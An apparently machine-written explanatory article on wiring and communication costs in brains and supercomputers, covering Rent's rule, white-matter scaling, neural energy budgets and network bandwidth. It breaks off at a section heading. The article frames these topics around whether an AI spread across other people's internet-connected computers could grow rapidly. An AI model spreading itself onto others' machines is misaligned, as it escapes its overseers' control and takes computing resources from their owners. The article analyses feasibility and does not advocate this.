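# The cost of communication in brains and supercomputers, and what it means for AI spread across networks

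## The claim and the terms it uses

A brain and a large computer both consist of many small parts that work by sending signals to one another. Engineers call the wires, switches and links that carry those signals the interconnect. A nerve fibre takes up room in the skull and uses energy with every pulse, while a cable in a data centre takes up room in a cabinet, draws power and costs money. An old claim is that communication makes up most of a brain or a large computer, and processing the smaller part.

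Some writers on AI argue that if a mind needs that much wiring, low-bandwidth connections would cripple an AI spread across ordinary computers on the internet, and it could not grow quickly by spreading to more of them. This argument is part of a long dispute over whether AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or months.

### Parts of a brain, parts of a computer

A neuron, or nerve cell, receives signals through branches called dendrites and sends its own signal along a single fibre, the axon, which may divide many times before it ends. A synapse is a junction where one neuron's axon meets another's dendrite, and its strength determines how much the signal affects the receiving cell. Much of learning consists of changes in these strengths. Anatomists divide brain tissue into gray and white matter. Gray matter holds the cell bodies, the dendrites, most of the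 synapses and the short local wiring. White matter is mostly long axons that run between distant regions, wrapped in a fatty sheath that speeds up their signals.

In a computer, processors do the arithmetic and memory holds the numbers they work on. Links carry numbers from place to place, and switches direct them onto the right link. Most current AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which are processors that do thousands of calculations at once and have fast memory beside them. Builders mount dozens of GPUs in a cabinet called a rack and fill a hall with racks.

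An AI model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, whose role is roughly that of synaptic strengths in a brain. During training, the computer runs the model on examples, calculates a small correction to each parameter that would have improved the result, and applies it. The full list of corrections, called the gradient, is as long as the model. Inference means running the finished model to get an answer, without changing its parameters. A large model has hundreds of billions of parameters, too many for one GPU's memory, so training and inference both produce traffic between chips.

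### The strong form, and what some writers infer from it

Hillis made a strong version of the claim for computers in *New Computer Architectures and Their Relationship to Physics*. In 1981, while designing a machine with about a million small processing cells at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he complained that computer science still treated wires as if they cost nothing, took up no space and delivered data instantly. As switching components shrank, he wrote, wires had come to account for most of a machine's cost and space, and moving data along them took most of its time. The power needed to drive a wire also rises with the number of inputs it feeds, so a wire feeding ten million inputs needs a million times as much power as one feeding ten.

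A University of Washington lecture slide, *An aside*, makes a similar claim about the human brain, saying without a source that it is more than 95% wire by volume. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that moving data dominates the energy use of artificial neural networks, and that the same pattern appears in biology, where sending a signal down an axon takes a lot of energy compared with processing it locally.

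Getting from there to a limit on AI takes several more steps. *Brain performance in TEPS*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues cautiously for the early ones. The brain would probably have evolved to use its resources elsewhere if signalling were not worth them. Large computers doing similar work also need substantial resources for communication, so a computer that matched the brain would plausibly find communication a bottleneck too. AI Impacts presents this as a suggestion rather than a strong implication, because a different architecture might have different limits. The same page also estimates the brain's signalling rate and compares it with that of supercomputers.

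The argument against scattered AI depends on two further claims. The first, that ordinary networks supply only a small fraction of the interconnect found inside a brain or a supercomputer, is true. The second, that there is no way to manage with less, is much harder to show. Communication's large share of the budget shows that the brain, as built, would suffer if its wiring were cut, but not how much signalling the task requires or how much less another design could use. Hillis himself took expensive wires as a reason to spread the work out. In his machine, each cell would pass messages only to its neighbours, which would relay them across a grid, and cells that exchanged many messages would move towards each other. All of this would still have happened within one machine, so it is no model for an AI on the internet, but it shows that a designer can respond to expensive wires by changing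 what has to travel along them.

### Four meanings of cost

Hillis conflated four costs that can vary separately: space, energy, money and time spent waiting. A machine could be nearly all wire by volume and still spend little time waiting for signals. Anyone who claims that communication is the dominant cost therefore needs to say which kind of cost they mean, and usually to define communication as well.

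*Making BREAD*, a review of what AI could borrow from biology, puts white matter alone at about half of the human brain's volume, and Wu and colleagues put it at about 60%. Gray matter is harder to classify. In the human entorhinal cortex, a region involved in memory, *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* (2025) reports that cell bodies fill only 1 to 9% of the volume, depending on the layer. Between 86 and 96% is neuropil, the axons, dendrites and synapses packed around the cell bodies. Karbowski's *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* (2014), using data from mice and cats, reports that axons and dendrites each take up about a third of cortical volume.

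If the brain is half white matter and half gray, those figures imply that wire fills roughly two thirds of it when only axons count as wire, and 93 to 98% when all the neuropil counts. The lecture slide's figure falls in the higher range. But that range counts synapses and dendrites as mere wire, although the strengths of synapses store much of what the brain has learned and dendrites do some of the processing. Wu and colleagues, who study dendrites, concede that they cannot cleanly separate the cost of gathering signals there from the cost of computing with them.

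Computers are easier to take apart than brains. Lockwood, in his notes on NVIDIA's hardware, counts 5,000 copper cables totalling two miles inside a single NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs. The average cable is therefore about 64 centimetres long, which is consistent with Hillis's earlier remark that most wires have to be short.

*Making BREAD* explains that white matter, the brain tissue with the highest proportion of wiring, uses less energy than gray matter because its axons have few of the ion channels through which charge leaks and has to be pumped back. Estimates of the total energy the brain uses for communication vary widely. AI Impacts puts it at 10% or more of the brain's energy, counting what is spent on signals and resting charge along axons, and warns that the true share could be much higher. *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (Levy and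 Calvert, 2021) gives a ratio that would make communication about 97% of the energy the two activities use together. Much of the gap arises because Levy and Calvert define computation narrowly, which leaves a great deal of the brain's activity counted as communication.

In computers, fetching two numbers from main memory takes roughly 64,000 times as much energy as adding them, according to an engineering review that Wu and colleagues cite. This ratio counts memory access as communication, which is reasonable because most of the energy goes into moving the data. It also assumes that the processor uses the numbers only once after fetching them. If the processor fetches each number once and uses it many times, the ratio per operation is correspondingly lower.

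Communication literally costs money only in computers. The cost covers cables, switches and network cards, and the total depends on whether one counts fast memory as processing or communication. The price also has to be weighed against what the machine is worth to its owner, who has reason to pay more for an expensive network, up to a point, before giving up. AI Impacts judged that using thousands of machines would already have been economical if that could have produced human-level AI.

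Waiting time, finally, is the share of the day in which processors sit idle because data has not arrived. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the research institute Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years if every machine exchanged the full gradient over a home connection at every step. The same article describes INTELLECT-1, a model of 10 billion parameters that was trained over the internet. Its machines worked alone for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes synchronising, so communication took up about 16% of the time. INTELLECT-1's much smaller size explains part of the difference, but its builders also made the exchanges rarer and shorter. Epoch AI concludes that bandwidth is unlikely to limit the scale of such training soon.

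Delay also matters most to the argument about scattered AI. An AI running on other people's computers would not pay for the space their cables fill, or for most of the electricity, but it would still have to wait for signals to arrive. Yet the evidence from brains is nearly all about space and energy, and the little there is about delay suggests, if anything, that it is less of an obstacle. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* notes that thin axons are slow. The lecture slide compares the brain to a digital computer with wires kilometres long, because the brain's signals take longer to arrive than the shortest time differences it can detect. That analogy shouldn't carry much weight, but brains evidently manage to think despite these delays.

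### Bandwidth and latency

The wait depends on two separate properties of a link. Bandwidth is how much data the link carries per second, and latency is the delay before a message sent over it arrives. If you sent 2,000 books by van to a friend ten hours' drive away, the latency would be high, because nothing would arrive for ten hours, but then all the books would arrive together. If you read the books aloud over the phone instead, your friend would hear the first word almost immediately, but reading them all would take about two years without sleep. For a question that needs a one-word answer, the phone would be better because its latency is lower and there is little data to send.

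The time a message takes is, to a first approximation, the latency plus the size of the message divided by the bandwidth:

$$T = L + \frac{S}{B}$$

The table gives both properties for the paths that data takes in a current AI system, from a GPU's own memory out to a home. Bandwidth is per GPU and in one direction. A terabyte (TB) is a trillion bytes and a megabyte (MB) a million.

| Path | 2025 hardware (GB300) | 2026 hardware (Vera Rubin) | 2026 rate as a multiple of home upload | Latency, roughly |
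|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU and its own memory | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 2,560,000 | under a microsecond |
| GPU to GPU within a rack | 0.9 TB/s | 1.5 TB/s | 200,000 | about a microsecond |
| GPU to the data-centre network | 0.1 TB/s | 0.225 TB/s | 30,000 | a few microseconds |
| Home internet upload | 7.5 MB/s | 7.5 MB/s | 1 | tens of milliseconds |

The 2026 column uses the current specification for the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack from NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips. The 2025 network rate also comes from NVIDIA, and the other two 2025 rates come from SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry. The home figure is the 60 megabits per second that Epoch AI takes as typical for consumers, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. NVIDIA's specification doesn't include latencies, so the last column gives only orders of magnitude.

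NVIDIA's bandwidth figures for links add the two directions together. For the links inside its GB200 rack, which are the same generation as the GB300's, NVIDIA gives 1.8 TB/s per GPU, while SemiAnalysis lists 0.9 TB/s. The table therefore halves the Vera Rubin figures of 3 TB/s within the rack and 0.45 TB/s to the network, assuming that the older convention still applies inside the rack. Higher figures for Vera Rubin have also been published. An earlier NVIDIA description works out at 3.6 TB/s per GPU within the rack. For memory, SemiAnalysis reported a target of 22 TB/s but expected the first shipments to be closer to 20 TB/s.

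The steps between the rows are very uneven. A 2026 GPU's bandwidth drops by a factor of about 13 between its own memory and a neighbour in the rack, by another factor of about 7 on the data-centre network, and by a further factor of 30,000 on the home connection. The gradient in Epoch AI's example, at four bytes per parameter, is about 2.7 TB. One GPU's share of the data-centre network could send that in 12 seconds, though in practice many GPUs would each send a piece at the same time and finish sooner. The home connection needs a little over four days, and as long again to pass the result back. Repeating this for some 235,000 training steps gives the 5,000 years.

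Latency worsens by less than bandwidth does, by a factor of perhaps tens of thousands from top to bottom, but it is harder to reduce. A customer can buy more bandwidth, and a programmer can compress the data or send it less often. But no signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 200 kilometres of glass fibre in a millisecond, so a message between machines 1,000 kilometres apart takes at least 5 milliseconds however good the equipment.

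Whether latency or bandwidth matters more depends on the size of the message. On a home connection with a latency of 20 milliseconds, the two terms in the formula are equal for a message of about 150,000 bytes. A gradient is millions of times larger than that, so the time to send it depends almost entirely on bandwidth. Extra bandwidth would hardly help a system that has to pass thousands of small messages back and forth, each sent only after the previous one arrives.

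## Why wiring grows faster than the units it connects

If every unit in a system has its own link to every other unit, the links soon far outnumber the units. Each of N units needs a link to the other N − 1, and each link serves two units, so the total is

$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

Linking every pair of units directly takes 45 links for 10 units, 499,500 for 1,000, and almost 5 billion for 100,000. At that size, each unit needs room for 99,999 links.

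Nobody builds large systems this way. Suppose instead that a designer divides the 100,000 units into 1,000 groups of 100, links every pair within a group, and adds a single link between each pair of groups. That takes 4.95 million links inside the groups and 499,500 between them, roughly a 900th of the full set. A message still crosses at most three links: one to the unit in its own group that connects to the destination group, one between the groups, and one to the destination unit. But the design reduces capacity. Any two groups form 10,000 pairs with one unit from each group, and these pairs used to have a link each but now share one. This works well only if most traffic stays within the groups.

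In a brain the all-to-all design fails even sooner, because wires take up room. Wen and Chklovskii (2005), in *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter*, modelled a network in which every neuron's branches pass close enough to every other neuron's to form a synapse. Adding neurons adds wiring, which pushes the neurons apart, so signals take longer to cross. Thicker fibres conduct faster but also enlarge the network, so beyond a certain thickness they increase the delay. Even at the best thickness, the delay grows as the number of neurons to the power 2/3. If the longest tolerable delay is about a millisecond, the network can have at most around 10,000 neurons, roughly the number in a cortical column (a small, densely wired patch of cortex). The human cortex has about 10 billion neurons, and connecting them all this way would raise the delay to several seconds.

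If neurons are densely wired to their neighbours and each has only one long fibre, the same model gives a delay of about 20 milliseconds. Both figures are reliable only to within about a factor of ten. The 20 milliseconds covers only one long fibre, but a signal between two arbitrary neurons may have to pass through several other cells.

### Rent's rule

Real circuits are neither fully connected nor limited to links between neighbours. In 1960 E. F. Rent, who worked at IBM, noticed a regularity in how they fall between these extremes, and Landman and Russo published it in 1971. Take a block of g units out of a larger circuit, where a unit might be a logic gate, and count the connections T that cross the block's edge. Then, approximately,

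$$T = t\,g^{p}$$

Here t is the number of connections that a single unit has, and p, the Rent exponent, lies between 0 and 1. If p is 1, a block's external connections grow in proportion to its size, as they would with random wiring. If p is 0, a block of a million units has no more external connections than a single unit. *Average Interconnection Length and Interconnection Distribution for Rectangular Arrays* (Gura and Abraham, 1989) gives a typical range of 0.57 to 0.75 for circuits.

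With t at 4 and p at 0.75, a block of 10,000 units has 4,000 external connections and a block of 100 million has 4 million. The larger block has 10,000 times as many units but only 1,000 times as many external connections, so it has a tenth as many per unit. When a system is divided among machines, using bigger machines therefore reduces outside traffic per unit of work but increases the total traffic between each machine and the rest.

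Rent's rule is an observation about existing designs. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*, which maps the wiring of the fruit fly's brain, describes the rule as inexact and without an underlying theory. Alcalde Cuesta, González Sequeiros and Lozano Rojo (2017) point out in *A method for validating Rent's rule for technological and biological networks* that it also overestimates the external connections of blocks that make up a sizeable part of the whole system.

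### Why the average wire gets longer

In a sparse network, the number of links per unit can stay constant as the system grows, but the links get longer if p is high enough. The threshold is 1 − 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions the units can occupy. It is 1/2 on the surface of a chip, which has two dimensions, and 2/3 inside a skull, which has three.

In d dimensions, a block of g units is about g^(1/d) units wide, so it has about g^(1−1/d) units on its boundary. If wires only joined neighbours, only those boundary units would connect to anything outside the block, and p would equal 1 − 1/d. A higher p means that some connections must start deeper inside the block or end farther away from it.

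Donath (1979) calculated how much wire this takes by counting it one level at a time. The argument, generalised to d dimensions, is as follows.

1. Divide a system of N units into blocks of g units. There are N/g blocks with t·g^p external connections each, which makes N·t·g^(p−1) in all.
2. Merge the blocks into larger ones, four squares to a bigger square or eight cubes to a bigger cube. Some of the connections counted in step 1 now lie inside the larger blocks. They are the same fraction of the total at every level, so their number is proportional to N·g^(p−1).
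3. Each of these wires spans roughly the width of a small block, g^(1/d). The length of wire needed at this level is therefore proportional to N·g^(p−1)·g^(1/d), or N·g^(p−(1−1/d)).
4. Add up the levels, from single units to the whole system. If p is below 1 − 1/d, each level needs less wire than the one beneath it, and the average length settles at a fixed value. If p is exactly 1 − 1/d, every level needs the same amount, and the average grows slowly, with the logarithm of N. If p is higher, the top levels need the most wire, and in a large system the average length grows as N^(p−(1−1/d)).

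When p = 0.75, each level in two dimensions has 71% as many wires as the one below it, but the wires are twice as long, so the level uses 41% more wire. In three dimensions, each level has 59% as many wires, again twice as long, and uses 19% more wire. The table adds up the levels for two systems, one 4,096 times the size of the other, and includes p = 0.5 for comparison. Lengths are multiples of the distance between neighbouring units.

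| Layout | Rent exponent | Average wire, 4,096 units | Average wire, 16.8 million units | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 0.50 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 times |
| Two dimensions | 0.75 | 5.7 | 45.3 | 8.0 times |
| Three dimensions | 0.50 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.2 times |
| Three dimensions | 0.75 | 2.4 | 6.5 | 2.7 times |

At the higher exponent, multiplying the number of units by 4,096 multiplies the amount of wire by about 37,000 in two dimensions and about 12,000 in three. The third dimension slows the growth of wiring a great deal, but wiring still grows faster than the number of units.

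Actual wires are shorter than this kind of calculation predicts. Donath presented his formula as an upper bound and found that wires in real layouts were about half that length. In the six circuits that Gura and Abraham tabulate, the measured average is between 47 and 65% of the prediction. This is to be expected, because the method assumes that a unit is equally likely to connect to any unit in a neighbouring block, whereas a competent designer puts connected units close together. The growth in wire length with circuit size is harder to check. Two of the six circuits have an exponent of 0.75. The average wire is 23% longer in the one with 2,148 cells than in the one with 576, whereas the formula gives an increase of 40%. The two circuits do different jobs, so this is weak evidence either way.

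Wisniewski, Fiorenza and Rand (2003), in *The Assessment of On-chip Wire-length Distribution Models*, ran a larger test on 100 circuits from an IBM processor. The models overestimated the total wire in some parts of the chip and underestimated it in others, often badly. Likely reasons include the models' failure to account for gaps between gates or for single signals that feed many gates. Rent's rule is better at explaining a trend than at predicting the wiring of any one machine.

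### Exponents in a worm, a human brain and a chip

Bassett, Greenfield and colleagues (2010), in *Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks*, applied the rule to nervous systems as well as electronics. They used the wiring diagram of the tiny worm *C. elegans*, a small chip circuit and two maps of the human brain. One map, from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of 259 volunteers, links two brain regions if their volumes vary together from person to person. The other came from scanning five volunteers with diffusion spectrum imaging (DSI), which traces bundles of nerve fibres.

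The researchers measured the first exponent without considering where the units were. A program repeatedly split the network in half, cutting as few links as possible each time, and they counted the units in each part and the links that crossed the cuts. For the second exponent, they placed 5,000 boxes of random sizes over the physical layout and counted the units inside each box and the links that crossed its boundary. For these networks, the first exponent is the lowest value the second could take, however the units were arranged, so a large gap between the two suggests that the units are placed inefficiently.

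To see how close each network came to minimal wiring, they left every unit in place and rewired the network with the same number of links, using the shortest ones that would keep all the units connected. They also rewired it at random.

| Network | Units | Exponent from cuts | Exponent from boxes | Average link, actual | Average link, random | Average link, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
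| Chip circuit | 440 gates | 0.73 | 0.90 | 7.8 | 10.9 | 1.2 |
| Worm | 277 neurons | 0.77 | 0.74 | 53.3 | 88.4 | 1.3 |
| Human brain, MRI | 104 regions | 0.75 | 0.83 | 3.0 | 12.0 | 1.9 |
| Human brain, DSI | 1,000 regions | 0.78 | 0.78 | 4.6 | 10.9 | 2.2 |

All the exponents are above the threshold, which is 1/2 for the flat chip and 2/3 for the nervous systems. Bassett and colleagues conclude that all the networks use wire economically without minimising it. That description fits the human brain, whose links are 1.6 or 2.1 times the minimum length, depending on the scan. It fits less well for the chip, at more than 6 times the minimum, and the worm, at about 40 times, although the worm's neurons have to reach the whole length of its body. The chip also has the widest gap between its two exponents, but the researchers produced its layout themselves with an optimisation program, so the gap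 may be due to a weakness in the program rather than a property of chips.

Minimal rewiring also changed the pattern of connections. The exponents from cuts fell to between 0.43 and 0.59, below the threshold in every case, so networks like these could grow without their average wire lengthening much. Bassett and colleagues infer that evolution and the chip market both favored richer connections despite the extra wire. They point out that high-performance computers have higher exponents than simple memory chips, and they used the human exponents to predict how white matter outgrows gray matter across mammals. Their inference is plausible, but nobody ran the rewired networks to see what they could no longer do.

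The exponents are less certain than two decimal places suggest. Alcalde Cuesta and colleagues got 0.67 for the worm by repeated cutting and between 0.75 and 0.92 by another method. The lowest value, 0.67, is almost exactly the threshold for three dimensions. The human scans show regions rather than neurons, MRI measures connections only indirectly, and DSI tends to miss long fibres. *The fractal brain*, a later review, treats it as an open question whether the rule holds for the mammalian cortex. If the human figures are roughly right, the effect is mild. In a network with ten times as many units, the average wire would be about 20 to 30% longer relative to the spacing between units.

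### How reusing data reduces traffic

Rent's rule gives the number of connections, but the amount of data they must carry depends on how often a processor can reuse data it already has. The standard example is matrix multiplication, which multiplies two rectangular tables of numbers and makes up most of the computation in a neural network.

To get one entry in the product of two n by n matrices, a computer multiplies each number in a row of the first by the matching number in a column of the second and adds up the results. That takes about 2n operations. The product has n² entries, so computing all of it takes about 2n³ operations. The two inputs and the output together contain only 3n² numbers, so the computer does about 2n/3 operations per number, or about 67 when n is 100 and 6,667 when n is 10,000. Adding the two matrices takes a third of an operation per number, whatever their size.

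A processor usually can't hold whole matrices in its own fast memory, so it works on square blocks of b by b numbers. Multiplying two blocks takes 2b³ operations on 2b² numbers, so the processor fetches 1/b numbers per operation. Multiplying two 10,000 by 10,000 matrices takes 2 trillion operations. If the processor fetches both numbers again for every multiplication, it fetches 2 trillion numbers. With blocks 100 wide it fetches 20 billion, and with blocks 1,000 wide, 2 billion. Larger blocks need more memory, however. Three blocks 1,000 wide contain 3 million numbers, a hundred times as many as three blocks 100 wide.

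The arithmetic intensity of a computation is the number of operations it performs per byte of data moved. If a processor can do 1,000 operations in the time its link takes to deliver one number, it needs blocks about 1,000 wide to stay busy. A slower link requires wider blocks, but the job is still possible.

Matrix multiplication follows the same geometry. A block of work with 2b³ operations exchanges about 3b² numbers with the outside, so its traffic grows as the number of operations to the power 2/3. In effect, matrix multiplication has a Rent exponent of 2/3. By contrast, a Fourier transform, which separates a signal into its frequencies, takes only about n log n operations on n numbers, so making it larger barely improves the ratio of operations to numbers. Greenfield and Moore (2009), in *Implications of Electronics Technology Trends to Algorithm Design*, note that each stage of the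 calculation divides easily among processors, but the exchanges between stages are complex.

Some researchers argue that the exponent for traffic on a chip with many processors depends on the software as well as the network, and that scattering a program's parts over the chip at random would make communication unacceptably inefficient. In *Communication Locality in Computation*, Greenfield (2010) tested programs on a simulated chip with 32 processors. One program, a simulation of water molecules, fitted Rent's rule closely. Another, which optimises chip layouts, had an exponent close to 1, meaning that its processors sent data to distant processors as readily as to near ones. Both programs ran on the same number of processors, so the difference came from the task. In an AI spread over many machines, traffic likewise depends on how much work each machine can do with the data it already holds,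 as well as on the number of machines.

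## How much of the brain is communication

*Cortical Composition Hierarchy Driven by Spine Proportion Economical Maximization* (Karbowski, 2015) compiled measurements of gray matter from the cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the brain, in six mammals. On average, axons and dendrites each fill about a third of the space. Spines, the small knobs on dendrites where most incoming synapses sit, fill about a ninth, as do glia, the cells that support and supply neurons. Capillaries fill little more than 1%. None of these shares shows a clear trend with brain size, although a human has nearly 5,000 times as much cortical gray matter as a mouse.

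The one-third shares for axons and dendrites are approximate. Axons fill 47% of the gray matter in rats and rabbits but only 28% in cats. The human figure for dendrites is 35%, plus or minus 24 percentage points, and Karbowski had no human figure for axons. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) gives figures of 4 kilometres of axon and 400 metres of dendrite per cubic millimetre of human cortex, with average diameters of 0.3 and 0.9 thousandths of a millimetre. If the fibres are cylinders, axons fill about 28% of the volume and dendrites about 25%, both a little below a third.

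Lennie assumes that the human cortex has a volume of 475 cubic centimetres. At those densities, it would contain 1.9 million kilometres of axon and 190,000 kilometres of dendrite. AI Impacts gives a much lower total of about 850,000 kilometres for all the axons and dendrites in the brain, with about a fifth of that in long-range fibres. Both totals are extrapolated from small samples, so a gap this large is not very surprising.

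Estimates of white matter's share also differ. *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter* (Zhang and Sejnowski, 2000) puts it at about 40%, compared with the half and 60% given earlier. The same paper gives 11% for mice and 27% for macaques, so the human brain has much more long-distance wiring for its size than most mammals' brains do.

### Why white matter outgrows gray matter

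Zhang and Sejnowski compared 59 mammal species, from shrews to elephants, and found that white matter volume scales as gray matter volume to the power 1.23. A cortex with ten times as much gray matter therefore has about 17 times as much white matter.

They derived the exponent from two assumptions. One is that every square millimetre of cortex sends out long fibres with the same total cross-section, whatever the size of the brain. The other is that the brain packs itself compactly, so that the average long fibre is about as long as the brain is wide. Let G be the volume of gray matter, T its thickness and W the volume of white matter. The cortex is a sheet with an area of G/T, so the total cross-section of its long fibres is proportional to G/T. Their length is proportional to the cube root of G. Multiplying cross-section by length gives

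$$W \propto \frac{G}{T}\,G^{1/3} = \frac{G^{4/3}}{T}$$

If all cortices were equally thick, the exponent would be 4/3, or 1.33. Larger brains have a slightly thicker cortex, with T growing roughly as G to the power 0.1, which lowers the predicted exponent to the measured 1.23.

The match is impressive for such a simple argument, but later data are less consistent. Bush and Allman (2003), in *The Scaling of White Matter to Gray Matter in Cerebellum and Neocortex*, measured 45 species and found an exponent of 1.28 for the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex in mammals. They found 1.13 for the cerebellum, a separate structure at the back of the brain, and the margins of error do not overlap. They suggest that the two structures differ in their connections or in the fine structure of their white matter. If so, the exponent depends partly on what a structure's neurons connect to, as well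 as on how tightly the tissue packs.

Ventura-Antunes, Mota and Herculano-Houzel (2013), in *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification*, found a larger difference when they counted neurons. Their exponents for white matter against gray matter are similar in the two groups they compared, 1.25 in rodents and 1.18 in primates. Against the number of neurons, however, the exponent is 2.0 in rodents and 1.1 in primates. Doubling the number of cortical neurons quadruples a rodent's white matter but only slightly more than doubles a primate's. Four of their animals illustrate the difference, with volumes for one half of the cortex:

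| Animal | Gray matter, mm³ | White matter, mm³ | White as a share of gray | Neurons, millions | White matter per million neurons, mm³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 107 | 9 | 8% | 7 | 1.3 |
| Capybara | 16,897 | 4,987 | 30% | 153 | 33 |
| Marmoset | 2,036 | 887 | 44% | 120 | 7 |
| Bonnet macaque | 13,220 | 9,114 | 69% | 830 | 11 |

The capybara, a rodent, has more gray matter than the macaque but only about half as much white matter. It also has far fewer neurons, so it has three times as much white matter per neuron. Ventura-Antunes and colleagues attribute the steep growth of white matter in rodents to neurons getting larger and long fibres getting thicker as the brain grows. In primates, the average thickness of the fibres hardly changes, and a smaller fraction of neurons sends an axon through the white matter as the cortex grows. Primates have thus added neurons without adding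 as much white matter as rodents would, by leaving a larger share of them with only local connections.

Mota and Herculano-Houzel were also among those who later rejected the universal law outright. In *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species* (2019), Mota, Dos Santos and colleagues found no single relation between white and gray matter volume across several groups of mammals. They also conclude that evolution has not optimised white matter volume to minimise wiring. They report that a different relation, which comes from their theory of how the cortex folds, does hold across all the groups. Gray matter volume divided by the square root of cortical thickness depends only on the total volume of the cortex, however many neurons it contains. On this account, the folding of the cortex leaves the white matter beneath it fairly compact, without any separate pressure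 to save wire.

White matter grows faster than gray matter under either theory. In both rodents and primates, the margin of error for the exponent lies entirely above 1. The theories disagree about the cause, and this weakens AI Impacts' inference that signaling must be useful enough to justify the resources the brain devotes to it. If the amount of white matter follows largely from the mechanics of folding, its volume is poor evidence of how much communication thinking requires. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity*, by Ardesch, Scholtens and colleagues, adds that comparative studies of primates suggest that white matter does not keep pace with the expanding cortex. This fits the falling fraction of long-distance neurons. Human brains may have a relatively large volume of white matter but still have few long-distance connections per neuron.

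### Why long axons have their own tissue

Wen and Chklovskii argue that the brain's local signals are faster because its long axons run separately from the local circuits instead of being mixed evenly among them.

A long axon that runs straight through a local circuit pushes the neurons there farther apart, which slows their signals to one another. Thickening the local wires cannot make up for this, because the speed of a bare wire rises only with the square root of its thickness. If all the local wires became four times as thick, signals would travel twice as fast, but the circuit could grow up to four times as wide, which would double the delay. It is better to route each long axon through the nearest bundle of white matter and bring it back into gray matter close to its target. The detour lengthens the axon, but extra thickness can compensate, because the speed of a sheathed axon rises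 in proportion to its thickness.

Separation has a drawback too. A neuron next to a bundle has fewer neighbours on that side and must reach farther on the other sides to make the same number of connections. Wen and Chklovskii find that separation pays once the combined cross-section of the long axons greatly exceeds that of a local circuit. If N is the number of neurons, D the thickness of a long axon and ℓ the width of a local circuit, the condition is

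$$N D^2 \gg \ell^2$$

With long axons a thousandth of a millimetre thick and local circuits half a millimetre wide, separate white matter starts to help at about 250,000 neurons. A mouse's neocortex has about 10 million neurons and a human's about 10 billion, so both are well above that threshold.

The same model predicts that gray matter is about a millimetre thick, to within a factor of ten. Measured thicknesses fall within that range, from 0.75 millimetres in the mouse to about 2.5 in humans and about 3 in the capybara. The model also predicts that a brain 1,000 times larger has a cortex 2.8 times as thick, but the trend across species is 2.2 times.

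Whether evolution was responding to delay is less certain. Wen and Chklovskii say they do not know how much short delays and rich connections mattered. Karbowski tested several rules that might explain the composition of gray matter, and minimising local delay did badly, since the best gray matter by that rule would contain no glia or blood vessels. Minimising the volume of wire came close to the real proportions, as did fitting in as many spines as possible while keeping each one small. Delay might still explain why long axons run in bundles, since that is a question of layout rather than composition.

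If Wen and Chklovskii are right, part of the volume of white matter is needed to carry signals quickly. A brain that could wait longer for distant signals could use thinner long axons, which take up less space. The amount of space devoted to communication therefore depends on how much delay the animal can tolerate and how many connections it needs.

### Three energy budgets

Neurons use most of their signalling energy to pump out sodium. A resting neuron keeps most sodium outside its membrane, which leaves the inside negatively charged. Some sodium leaks in constantly, and more enters when an action potential, or spike, travels along the axon and when a synapse opens channels in the receiving neuron's membrane. Pumps push it back out using ATP, the molecule that carries energy within cells. Neurons also use smaller amounts of ATP to release and recycle neurotransmitters, the chemicals that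 carry signals across synapses.

Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An Energy Budget for Signaling in the Grey Matter of the Brain*, added up these costs for rodents, using the anatomy of neurons and the number of ions that cross their membranes. Spikes were the largest, at 47% of the total. But the calculation used a measurement from the giant axon of a squid, where sodium flows in while potassium is already flowing out, so each spike admits four times the minimum sodium. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, replaced this factor of four with 1.24, a value measured in mammalian cortex. This correction alone cut the share of spikes to 21% and raised the share of currents at receiving synapses from 34% to 50%.

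Lennie had meanwhile estimated the human figure from the opposite direction, starting with how much glucose the living cortex uses. He assumed that half of the resulting ATP goes to the sodium pumps. He then subtracted what neurons and glia need to maintain their resting charge and assigned the remainder, 13% of the total, to spikes and the synaptic currents they cause. The table divides his 13% in the proportions he gives for a single spike.

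| Process | Rodent gray matter (Attwell and Laughlin) | Rat cortex (Howarth and colleagues) | Human cortex (Lennie) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 47% | 21% | about 6% |
| Currents at receiving synapses | 34% | 50% | about 7% |
| Resting charge | 13% | 20% | 38% |
| Transmitter release and recycling | about 6% | 9% | under 2% |
| Everything else | excluded | excluded | about 48% |

The columns have different denominators. Attwell and Laughlin's and Howarth and colleagues' percentages are shares of signalling energy only, while Lennie's are shares of all the energy the cortex uses, including the upkeep of its cells. Howarth and colleagues also assume that each neuron fires four times a second, whereas the energy left over in Lennie's estimate is enough for only about one spike per neuron every six seconds. Spikes and synaptic currents use energy each time a neuron fires, but maintaining the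 resting charge takes the same energy whether it fires or not, so neurons that fire less use a larger share of their energy on resting charge.

The balance also varies within the brain. Howarth and colleagues estimate that maintaining the resting charge uses 54% of signalling energy in the rat's cerebellum, while synaptic currents use only 22%. The difference comes mainly from the granule cells, which are tiny and numerous. Each has an axon about 4.5 millimetres long but receives only about four inputs, so most of its energy goes on keeping the axon charged at rest.

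White matter is mostly axons, so it would presumably add to communication's share of the brain's energy use. *Axons*, a commentary in *eLife*, reports estimates that white matter uses a third as much energy as gray matter, mostly on spikes and on restoring the resting charge. If half the brain is white matter, it uses about a quarter of the brain's energy. According to the commentary, researchers still understand this part of the budget poorly because they have had difficulty measuring how much ATP axons use while conducting spikes.

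### How Levy and Calvert reach 35 to 1

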